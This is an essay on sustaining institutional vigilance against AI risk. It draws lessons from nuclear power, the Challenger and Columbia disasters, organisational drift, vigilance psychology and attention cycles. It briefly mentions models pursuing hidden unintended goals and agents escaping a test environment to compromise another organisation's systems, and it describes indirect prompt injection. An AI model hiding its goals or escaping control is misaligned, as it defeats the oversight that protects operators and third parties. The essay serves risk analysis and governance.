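# Sustaining institutional vigilance against AI risk over decades

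## What does it mean for an institution to stay vigilant about AI?

Institutional vigilance is an organisation's continuing ability to detect signs of danger, judge them correctly and act on them, even when nothing has gone wrong for years. People who study nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have long worried about it. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence because of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A criminal might use such a model to break into a hospital's computers, or a terrorist might use one to make a biological weapon. A model might also work towards goals its developers never intended and hide that it was doing so.

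If nobody finds a way to remove these dangers for good, some ordinary organisation will have to keep watch for as long as people build and use the models, which may well mean decades. It will have rivals, a budget that a finance ministry or a board of directors can cut, and staff with careers to think about, many of whom could earn more elsewhere. In most years, if its work goes well, it will have no disaster to point to when asked to justify its budget.

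### Ending a danger and bounding it

Ending a risk means removing its source for good, while bounding it means keeping the danger low through continuing effort. Alvin Weinberg, the American physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973, considered both for nuclear power. In *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) thought that engineers could seal the most radioactive waste in rock formations and then largely leave it alone. But a large reactor holds about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, and he pointed out that one operating in 500 years would hold just as much, so society could never be finished with reactor safety.

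It is hard to say what ending the risk from AI would look like. A method that guaranteed that every model did what its operators intended would end one danger, but people could still misuse such a model. A worldwide ban on frontier models would end less of the risk than it seems to, because inspectors would have to keep looking for hidden data centres, which is bounding the risk rather than ending it. Companies and governments now mostly bound the risk by testing each new model, adding safeguards, monitoring how people use it and fixing what breaks.

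In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, which people and organisations can keep under control without drastic intervention. They want policy to aim at resilience. In the future they describe, controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's work. This hopeful outcome still depends on people staying good at that work.

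### Four abilities

Vigilance consists of four abilities: detecting a sign of danger, interpreting it, acting on it, and renewing the people and knowledge that make the other three possible. An organisation can lose any one of them and keep the others.

Detecting a failure depends on monitoring the right things. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on the escape, known as the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents chained together several software exploits and compromised another organisation's live systems. A laboratory that recorded only whether an agent finished its task could miss such an escape.

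Interpretation is difficult. An analyst who finds something odd in the logs has to decide whether it is a fault in the test, a harmless quirk or an early sign of something worse, and with AI it is often hard to tell an alarming anomaly from normal behaviour. Good news needs interpreting too, because the evaluations may never have tested for the behaviour that matters. Barkett and colleagues describe a model that passes its evaluations, goes on sale and causes no incident, which its developer takes as proof that both the model and the evaluations are sound.

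An institution can recognize a risk and still fail to act on it. For example, AI companies employ red teams to attack a model and find its weaknesses. A red team may find a serious weakness, understand it and report it, but the company may still release the model on schedule because nobody on the team has the authority to delay it.

Renewal is the easiest of the four to neglect because the damage takes time to appear. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making models do what people intend), resigned in May 2024, OpenAI lost whatever knowledge he had not written down. Knowledge also becomes outdated even if nobody leaves. A test that was hard for the models of 2024 may reveal very little about a model of 2026, so a team that keeps running it could have complete results and still not know how dangerous the new model is.

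Outsiders can check only part of an institution's vigilance. They can count the evaluations a company publishes or the staff a government body employs, but they usually learn whether managers would act on a bad result only when one arrives.

### Who keeps watch

AI companies' own safety staff see the most, because they can examine a model during training, read internal logs and question the engineers who built it. They also have the expertise to judge a frontier model, which comes largely from building one. Barkett and colleagues argue that this expertise therefore concentrates inside the companies, and that each year of progress widens the gap between what a developer and any outside body can assess. But safety staff can stop a release only if their employer lets them. Several companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests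 for and what it will do if it finds them, but each company writes its own framework, runs the tests and enforces the result.

Regulators have powers that company safety teams lack, but they see less of what companies are doing. Depending on the statute, a regulator can refuse approval, impose a fine or order a product off the market. How much it knows depends on what companies must disclose and whether it has staff who can understand the disclosures. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents this kind of regulation as reassuring, citing the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. Its argument depends on the claim that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less while companies develop it. The Hugging Face incident counts against that claim, because the agents were still under evaluation when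 they got into someone else's systems. A regulator that waited for a finished product would have acted too late.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks, though it may go by another name (Britain and the United States have both renamed theirs). Its staff can run demanding tests and have no product to sell. But they generally have only the access that a developer agrees to give, often for a limited time before a release, and they may know nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. An institute can warn the company, brief ministers and publish its findings, but it cannot block a model's release unless a legislature has given it that power.

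People inside AI companies see the most evidence of risk, and regulators, who have the strongest powers, see the least. A warning may have to pass from a company's engineers to an institute's testers and then to a regulator before anyone outside the company can act on it, and each organisation has its own reasons to be slow. Vigilance has to be judged across all these organisations together, because an alert institute is of little use if the regulator has stopped reading its reports.

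### Weinberg's bargain

In a 1971 lecture, published in *Science* in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", Weinberg asked whether institutions could keep up this kind of watch. "We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain", he said (also quoted in Roberto and Nestor, *Alvin M. Weinberg*, 2014). In the German legend, Faust sells his soul to the devil for knowledge and power.

Weinberg (1996), in *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese version of a sequel to the lecture, restated what nuclear engineers offered society and what they required in return. They offered unlimited energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. He had said in 1971 that even ordinary reactors produced energy more cheaply than fossil fuel and, if properly handled, with almost no pollution. In exchange, society had to provide institutions that stayed constantly vigilant and lasted as long as the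 danger did, though it had no experience of doing either.

Nuclear power required so much vigilance because of the way it does harm. A coal plant gives off carbon dioxide even when it runs perfectly, but a reactor's serious harms, as Weinberg observed, appear only when the system fails. His argument therefore depends on the probability of failure, which rises with the number of reactors. The best-known estimate of the time put the chance of a meltdown at 0.00005 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that gives 0.005 meltdowns a year, or one in 200 years, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, it gives 0.5 a year, or one every two years. So as the industry grows, each reactor has to become safer to keep the total risk constant, in this case a hundred times safer.

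In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg wanted reactors confined to a small number of isolated, well-guarded sites, with a professional staff whose chief carried at least as much responsibility as the pilot of a jumbo jet. He wanted operators that would last as long as their reactors stayed radioactive, and some guarantee that responsibility would not lapse if an accident bankrupted an operator. His example of such longevity, in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, was the body of dedicated professionals that had maintained the dikes of Holland for about 1,000 years. He was wary of the comparison, and recalled that Hitler had also expected his Reich to last 1,000 years.

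Weinberg did not ask for all this at once, because he thought ordinary improvements should be enough for the first generation of reactors, which would be limited in number and would eventually run short of cheap uranium. He calculated one expected meltdown in the United States over that generation's entire lifetime, and thought better technology would probably prevent even that one. In March 1979, soon after he wrote, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down.

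His own career offers a little evidence of how institutions treat people who ask for more vigilance. Roberto and Nestor write that his safety concerns brought him into growing conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and that late in 1972 he learned he would lose the directorship of his laboratory. They do not say that the conflict caused the loss.

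The engineers also fell short on their half of the bargain. By 1990 the world had 426 reactors, which supplied about 6 per cent of its primary energy, but Weinberg conceded that breeder reactors had proved so expensive that the promise of limitless energy had lost its appeal. The reactors still needed watching for just as long, despite the disappointing return.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

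Many writers on AI have drawn lessons from nuclear history, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

AI resembles nuclear power in the main respect, which is that neither a model nor a reactor gives warning of failure while it works as intended, so the people guarding against failure will spend most of their time seeing little of concern. In both cases the chance of a failure somewhere also grows with the number in operation. This may be worse for AI, since thousands of copies of one model share whatever flaw it has and could fail together. AI is also hard to stop using. Weinberg remarked that once a $75 billion nuclear industry existed, the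 need to keep it going was overwhelming, and businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI will feel much the same need.

The analogy is weakest on the pace of change. Weinberg's watchmen would have guarded the same 15 billion curies for centuries, and what one generation learned about radioactivity would have served the next, whereas AI changes within months. Longevity, the quality he prized most, could even do harm if it preserved an institution whose methods suited models that nobody uses any more. His idea of a few permanent sites is also hard to apply to software, which people can copy and inspectors struggle to detect, although the data centres that train the largest models are physical sites.

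Competition is another difference, though a smaller one than it first appears. The private firms that build frontier AI are racing each other. American nuclear power was also largely in private hands, and Weinberg complained of a "crazy-quilt" of about 300 generating companies, but those companies were not competing to build a more powerful reactor every few months.

AI offers few physical signs of trouble, whereas a technician can measure radiation and an engineer can inspect a worn seal and work out afterwards why it failed. Barkett and colleagues regard this as a weakness in their own use of past disasters to explain AI companies, but also as a reason for more concern, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. Nuclear regulators have also had accidents to learn from. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated its rules after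 Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas those who fear an AI catastrophe often describe one that would leave no second chance.

The comparison is still useful. Hatz argues that we learn something even from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems true of Weinberg's bargain, whose demand for lasting vigilance applies to AI better than his remedies do. AI also has one advantage. Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI safety know far more about how organisations fail than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator did at a comparable stage, but doubt that this knowledge is enough while the pressures inside AI companies stay the same.

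### How vigilance decays

Vigilance can decay in several ways, and more than one may affect the same organisation. People come to accept departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed them, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Production pressure, in which schedules, costs and competition work against safety, may move an organisation towards the limit of safe operation through many small steps that each look reasonable at the time. Warnings get stuck between departments and never reach anyone who could act on them. In what Anthony Downs named the issue-attention cycle, public concern rises suddenly and then fades, usually before anyone has solved the problem. Budgets tend to fall as concern fades. Experienced staff leave, and their successors inherit the procedures without the reasons for them. An industry may also steer its regulator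 towards serving the industry's interests instead of the public's, which is called regulatory capture.

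## Why do organisations stop noticing warning signs?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the seals that failed. Diane Vaughan spent a decade working out how NASA came to accept the damage, and most later writing on how organisations stop noticing danger draws on her account. Psychologists have studied the simpler problem of why a person watching for something rare often misses it.

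### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any burn on a ring therefore meant that the joint was not working as designed.

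In a test in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A second memo, which Ray wrote and his branch chief signed in 1979, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the branch chief.

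After the second space shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. It remained the deepest erosion found on a primary O-ring in that kind of joint on any recovered booster, so later erosion there could always look milder than damage the shuttle had already survived.

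In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It moved the joint from category 1R (R for "redundant") to category 1, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, and the shuttle kept flying with the joint. Several managers involved told the Commission that they had still expected the backup to work in all but the worst cases.

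Engineers then worked out how much damage a ring could take, although gas was never supposed to reach the rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of 0.005 inches. When two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, Marshall officially accepted some erosion, writing in its tracking record that it might recur and that this was no constraint on future launches.

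One of the safety checks probably made the seal problem worse. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the rings to look for leaks, and by early 1984 they had raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The extra pressure seems to have punched holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which gave hot gas a path to them. Only one of the first nine flights showed a problem in the joints between segments, but over half of the flights after the change did. If the joints at the nozzle and igniter are included, eight of the nine flights in 1985 had gas or heat damage at a seal.

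On one of those flights, in April 1985, a backup ring eroded, which meant that the primary ring had failed. Marshall responded with a "launch constraint", which its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch told the Commission they had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

### The teleconference

The forecast for launch time on the morning of 28 January was 26°F. The coldest previous launch, a year earlier, had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the primary rings. On the evening of the 27th, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

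The engineers' case for a delay had gaps. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for it, said that he could not quantify his concern, and somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation to delay but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During the break its senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

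In an ordinary review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because they had always held before, but under the usual rule the lack of data would have been enough to stop the launch.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented, but nobody that night charted temperature against damage for every launch. Two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, later made that comparison and found a clear relationship. In the Commission's list of flights, all four launches below 65°F had gas or heat damage in a joint between booster segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

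### Did the managers gamble?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival becomes a reason to pull the trigger again. Many readers of the Commission's report came to believe that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly taken a chance and broken rules to do it. Vaughan believed this too at first. She recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she had picked the launch as an example of organisational misconduct, and that it took her more than a year to find that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules.

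The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman in the booster paperwork, was NASA's official wording and appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts too. NASA required engineers to judge whether the dangers that remained after all their precautions were acceptable. A waiver, which the Commission had read as a way of ignoring the constraint, was a signed record that somebody had carried out an extra review.

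The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had agreed with the managers for years. They had written the earlier analyses that found the seals safe enough, and they had once obtained a two-month delay over a different concern. Vaughan found the same sequence after many flights. Damage appeared, the engineers treated it as a possible danger, they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the next successful flight turned that judgement into a precedent. She named this process the normalization of deviance.

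Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* explains why NASA kept flying the space shuttle for so long despite recurring damage to its boosters. Two of its three reasons are a shared belief and what Vaughan calls the culture of production. The people working on the boosters came to believe that the damage was acceptable. The warning signs were mixed or weak, because damage came irregularly, each case seemed to have its own local cause, and a clean flight often followed a repair. By the time damage became frequent, they saw it as routine. The culture of production reinforced this. Congress had approved the shuttle as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, and engineers trained to trade safety against cost and schedule saw nothing odd in flying while they studied a problem.

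Her third reason is structural secrecy, by which she means that an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from understanding what their colleagues know. NASA's reviews were adversarial and open, but the reviewers depended on the booster team for their information. A day of argument at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top.

Some facts still count against her account. The erosion of 1981 went unreported, which is hard to describe as following procedure. She correctly points out that Ray's 1977 memo objected only to leaving the design unchanged, but his 1979 memo was much harsher. Boisjoly, who read her manuscript, complained, "You make us sound like puppets." Her best evidence that the decision was not a gamble is that all but one of the contractor's engineers left the teleconference expecting the cold to cause more damage to the rings,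 but not a catastrophe.

The disagreement matters because penalties deter people who know they are taking a risk. If Vaughan is right, tougher penalties would have changed little at NASA, where nearly everyone believed the launch was safe. She cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies. Only two of the cases showed anyone carefully weighing the pros and cons.

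### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that budget pressure had returned to NASA and that few of the senior people who had lived through Challenger remained. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing.

NASA had made many reforms in between. It redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, brought astronauts into management and began recording anomalies so engineers could follow trends. It also created a headquarters safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the Commission had asked for. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. In September 2001 a NASA official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

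The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off the space shuttle's external tank on every mission, and that one piece, the left bipod ramp, had come off on about 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Each safe return made the foam loss seem more like a maintenance matter. Vaughan's *System Effects* recounts that, days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit Columbia's wing and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

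The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that old habits "had returned to NASA", including a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected performance. The shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA had handed some of its safety oversight to contractors. The Board quoted Weinberg's Faustian bargain and doubted that NASA, Congress or the White House had fully kept their side of it.

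Columbia shows that the pattern can outlast the people involved, a published diagnosis and a serious attempt at reform. It is weaker as confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she joined the Board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. She also warns against judging the reforms only by the accident they failed to prevent, since nobody can count the accidents they did prevent.

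Even the second round of reform had a tight schedule. On 16 December 2003, NASA advertised for a contractor to change its culture, with proposals due on 6 January.

### Drift without a warning

At NASA, engineers saw the damage and explained it away. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a process that can happen without visible damage. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation's ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The first is the cost beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the second is the effort beyond which staff cannot keep up the work, and the third is the point beyond which accidents happen.

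Managers feel the limit on costs in every budget and workers feel the limit on their workload every day, so both groups keep looking for cheaper and easier ways to do the job. Rasmussen compared these small experiments to the random motion of particles in a fluid. People keep the changes that save money or effort, and over time the work drifts towards the limit of safe operation, which they cannot feel. A safety campaign counters this drift only while it lasts.

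Backup systems help hide an organisation's drift towards the boundary of safe operation. If a plant has four layers of protection and someone bypasses one, nothing happens, and the shortcut looks harmless. Whether it is harmless depends on what other people have done to the other three layers, which the person taking the shortcut may have no way of knowing. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and teach people to work near it, because he thought the pressure towards it would never stop.

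Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, developed the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). Barkett and colleagues credit him with showing how drift works over time, as each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. Dekker also argued that the bodies meant to protect against failure can take part in the drift. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a worn screw assembly in the tail failed, killing all 88 people on board. The manufacturer had recommended greasing the part every 300 to 350 flying hours. With the regulator's acceptance, the airline lengthened the interval to about 2,550 hours in stages, none of them large compared with the one before.

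With frontier AI, the boundary between safe and unsafe practice can move, because tests go out of date as models improve. A company could therefore drift into danger without changing its procedures.

### People who watch for rare events

Even an organisation with sound rules and no pressure to cut corners may depend on somebody watching a screen. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In an experiment published as *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. They had to press a key when they saw it make a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of the two-hour session.

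The volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Most of the decline therefore came early, and the volunteers were motivated and could see well. Later researchers have found the same effect many times. In a 1995 meta-analysis, Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and confirmed that people become worse at telling signals from background as they keep watching, though how much worse depends on the task.

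In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how rarity affects what people notice. Volunteers searched for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom found one had learned to give up sooner.

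Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect disappeared if people could take back their last answer, which suggested that many of the misses were slips of the finger. Wolfe's group then used harder, baggage-like pictures and found that people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The effect also appears in professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, compared with 12 per cent when they read the same images in a set where half had cancer.

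People also tend to miss failures in automatic systems whose reliability is steady. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes failed, and the volunteers were supposed to notice. They caught about a third of the failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. Researchers call this lapse in monitoring "automation complacency". A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

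Newer studies find something similar when people oversee AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 per cent to below 50 per cent. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess job applications using algorithms of differing quality. Recruiters with a better algorithm made less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

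People who oversee AI agents may be changing how they watch as well as how much. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about a fifth of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than two-fifths. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to step in or grown used to trusting it, and usage records cannot show which.

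These findings are relevant to AI safety work because its conditions are similar. Someone who reviews a model's logs for signs of sabotage is looking for a very rare event, usually alongside other work and often after software has sorted the cases. As models behave better, reviewers get less practice at spotting misbehaviour. An organisation can partly compensate, for instance by sharing the work among several people or planting tests, but it first has to accept that even conscientious staff will miss things.

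### The same pattern in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue in a September 2026 paper that AI companies are already going through what NASA went through. They draw four mechanisms from disaster research. Production pressure puts the burden of proof on those who want caution. Past success gives false assurance. Structural secrecy keeps safety findings from people who could act on them. Independent oversight erodes as overseers and companies come to trust each other. Their main example of this erosion is the Boeing 737 MAX.

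In their historical cases, they say, the mechanisms appeared singly, whereas frontier AI companies have all four at once. No frontier laboratory is much more than a decade old, whereas NASA drifted despite mature procedures and Boeing despite five decades of experience with the 737. Their evidence is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. Commercial competition is plain to see, and it plausibly discourages delay. For structural secrecy, they rely partly on public statements by safety researchers who left, who may not be typical of those who stayed. They call outside oversight of AI embryonic, so "erosion" is an odd word for what has happened to it.

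The word "deviance" has a similar problem. NASA began with a standard, that gas should not touch the rings, and Vaughan could measure each later decision against it. AI companies have few such standards. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, since whatever the industry does becomes the baseline and practices that would look deviant elsewhere pass as normal. That may be true, but it also makes their claim harder to check, because without a fixed standard people can disagree about whether a change is drift or a reasonable adjustment to new information.

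The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument about the trust that companies place in the output of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. In a passage quoted in Willison (2025), *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he says that these models do not reliably follow their instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides commands in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text may carry them out. Companies still let models take consequential actions based on text from such sources. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or drop human review because "it worked last time".

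Security engineers held before AI that a program should not act on untrusted input without checking it, and Rehberger's claim relies on this rule to identify products that depart from it. His claim is also testable, because a company can attack its own product before criminals do and count how often the attack succeeds. The count would show whether the company's confidence was justified, but showing that the confidence came from past success would require a record of the company's decisions.

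### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX are famous because people died or a reactor melted. Anyone who studies only such cases will find drift in all of them, because after an accident almost any history of small changes can look like a slide towards it. They will not learn how many organisations drifted just as far and came to no harm.

Vaughan notes that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category of danger as the booster joint, and NASA flew with accepted risks on many components throughout the programme. Two of those accepted problems each destroyed a shuttle in the course of 113 flights. That was a terrible record for a crewed vehicle, but most decisions to fly with a known flaw still ended safely, so an engineer who argued from past success would have been right nearly every time. The Commission's evidence was also selective.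 Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". They defend choosing disasters on practical grounds, saying that only a disaster produces the investigations and published documents such a study needs, and that organisations that are still intact keep those records private. They also cite a systematic review of 33 studies, which found signs of normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review helps to show that the process is common, but it does not give a rate of disaster. It was also always likely to find examples of normalization, because it covered research that set out to apply Vaughan's idea.

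Their reply supports the modest claim that capable people can follow their procedures into a disaster, because one well-documented case is enough to show this and Vaughan supplied one. But they could not say that an AI company is probably heading for disaster without knowing what happened to comparable organisations that also drifted, and nobody has assembled that comparison. The laboratory experiments are stronger here because the researchers chose the conditions and counted successes as well as misses. However, the experiments mostly measured individuals over minutes or hours, so their results cannot be applied directly to an institution that has to stay alert for decades.

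Barkett and colleagues propose a way to look for drift before a disaster, by examining how companies revise their public safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, the revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. The researchers call this a partial test. Timing alone will not settle much, because a rival releases a new model every few weeks and almost any revision will come soon after a release. The direction of the changes should be more informative, provided that someone compares the old and new versions.

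## What happens to attention and budgets when no disaster comes?

An organisation can keep its safety standards and still lose the funding for them. Congress and the White House let the space shuttle's budget shrink in the quiet years before the Columbia accident. Both answer to voters, who can follow only a few problems at a time and seldom hear about a danger that somebody is keeping under control.

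### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs asked how long the public would stay interested in pollution, which had become a national cause within a few years. His essay argued that public interest in most domestic problems passes through five stages, whether or not the problems change. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of the essay.

In the first, pre-problem stage, the harm already exists, and is often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also euphorically confident that society can soon solve the problem. In the third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the cause, as drivers do from the traffic that produces smog. Interest declines in the fourth stage because some people lose heart, some feel threatened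 and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then a newer problem has usually reached the second stage. In the fifth stage, the original problem gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs believed that the agencies and programmes governments set up while interest is high almost always survive and often do some good, so a problem gets more attention after the cycle than before it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration had created to fight poverty and which was still running in 1972, on less money than the task required. But President Nixon began dismantling the office in 1973, and a successor agency took over what remained in 1975 and closed in 1981. Some of the office's programmes outlived both agencies, including Head Start, which prepares poor children for school.

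He also expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These problems tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. City riots held the public's attention while they were on television every night, and interest in their causes fell once the riots stopped.

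Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's account, which he had based on his own impressions, against a record of changes in the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They counted 2,071 occasions on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade: the 1930s for commerce, the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy and the environment. They could compare 12 areas with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of these areas and in the following decade in four.

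Activity did not fall back to its old level, either. In the areas with enough years on both sides of the peak, Peters and Hogwood found on average 66 per cent more activity after the peak than before it, much of it spent replacing organisations that the government had set up in a hurry. This supports Downs, though less firmly than the average suggests. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, had 16 events in the 1930s and about 16 per decade after the peak in their figures. The measure is also a flawed guide to vigilance because it counts closing an agency, or merging two to save money, as activity, so a policy area could look busy while the government was losing interest in it.

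Public attention seems to come in waves, but Downs's five stages are a poor guide to when the next one will come. Studies of news coverage find the waves more reliably than the stages. *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States* reports that attention to the 2016 Zika epidemic peaked in February, when health authorities raised an international alert, and again in August, when the Olympics opened in Rio de Janeiro. *COVID-19 Discourse on Twitter in Four Asian Countries* cites research in which South Korean coverage of the H1N1 flu pandemic rose and fell through five phases of its own. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* reports that the identification of Rice's whale set off no news cycle, and that writers since Downs think a broad topic such as climate change can stay on the public agenda indefinitely. In *Attention Cycles and Frames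 in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, Nisbet and Huge (2006) complained that researchers had often observed these waves but had done little to test the theory behind them.

### Long quiet and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a rival account, in which the quiet periods need as much explaining as the bursts. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they compare ordinary policymaking to a thermostat. If one group pushes policy too far its way, its opponents organise and push back, so little changes from year to year. Often a small circle of officials and interest groups runs a policy for decades, protected by rules about who may take part and by a favourable public image of its work.

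These arrangements can collapse quickly, for two reasons. People copy each other, so a politician is more likely to take up an issue after seeing colleagues do so. People also judge a complicated matter by only one or two of its aspects at a time, so their opinion of the whole may change when their attention moves to a neglected aspect. Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter", as Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, but two decades later they regarded it as dangerous and somehow devious. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium.

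Baumgartner and Jones also distinguish waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism. When the public is excited about a new technology, the industry and sympathetic officials can build institutions that protect it for decades, whereas criticism tends to break up such institutions. For Downs, the danger is that interest fades before anyone has solved the problem. On Baumgartner and Jones's account, it matters more who designs the institutions while attention is high, because those institutions will last after it fades.

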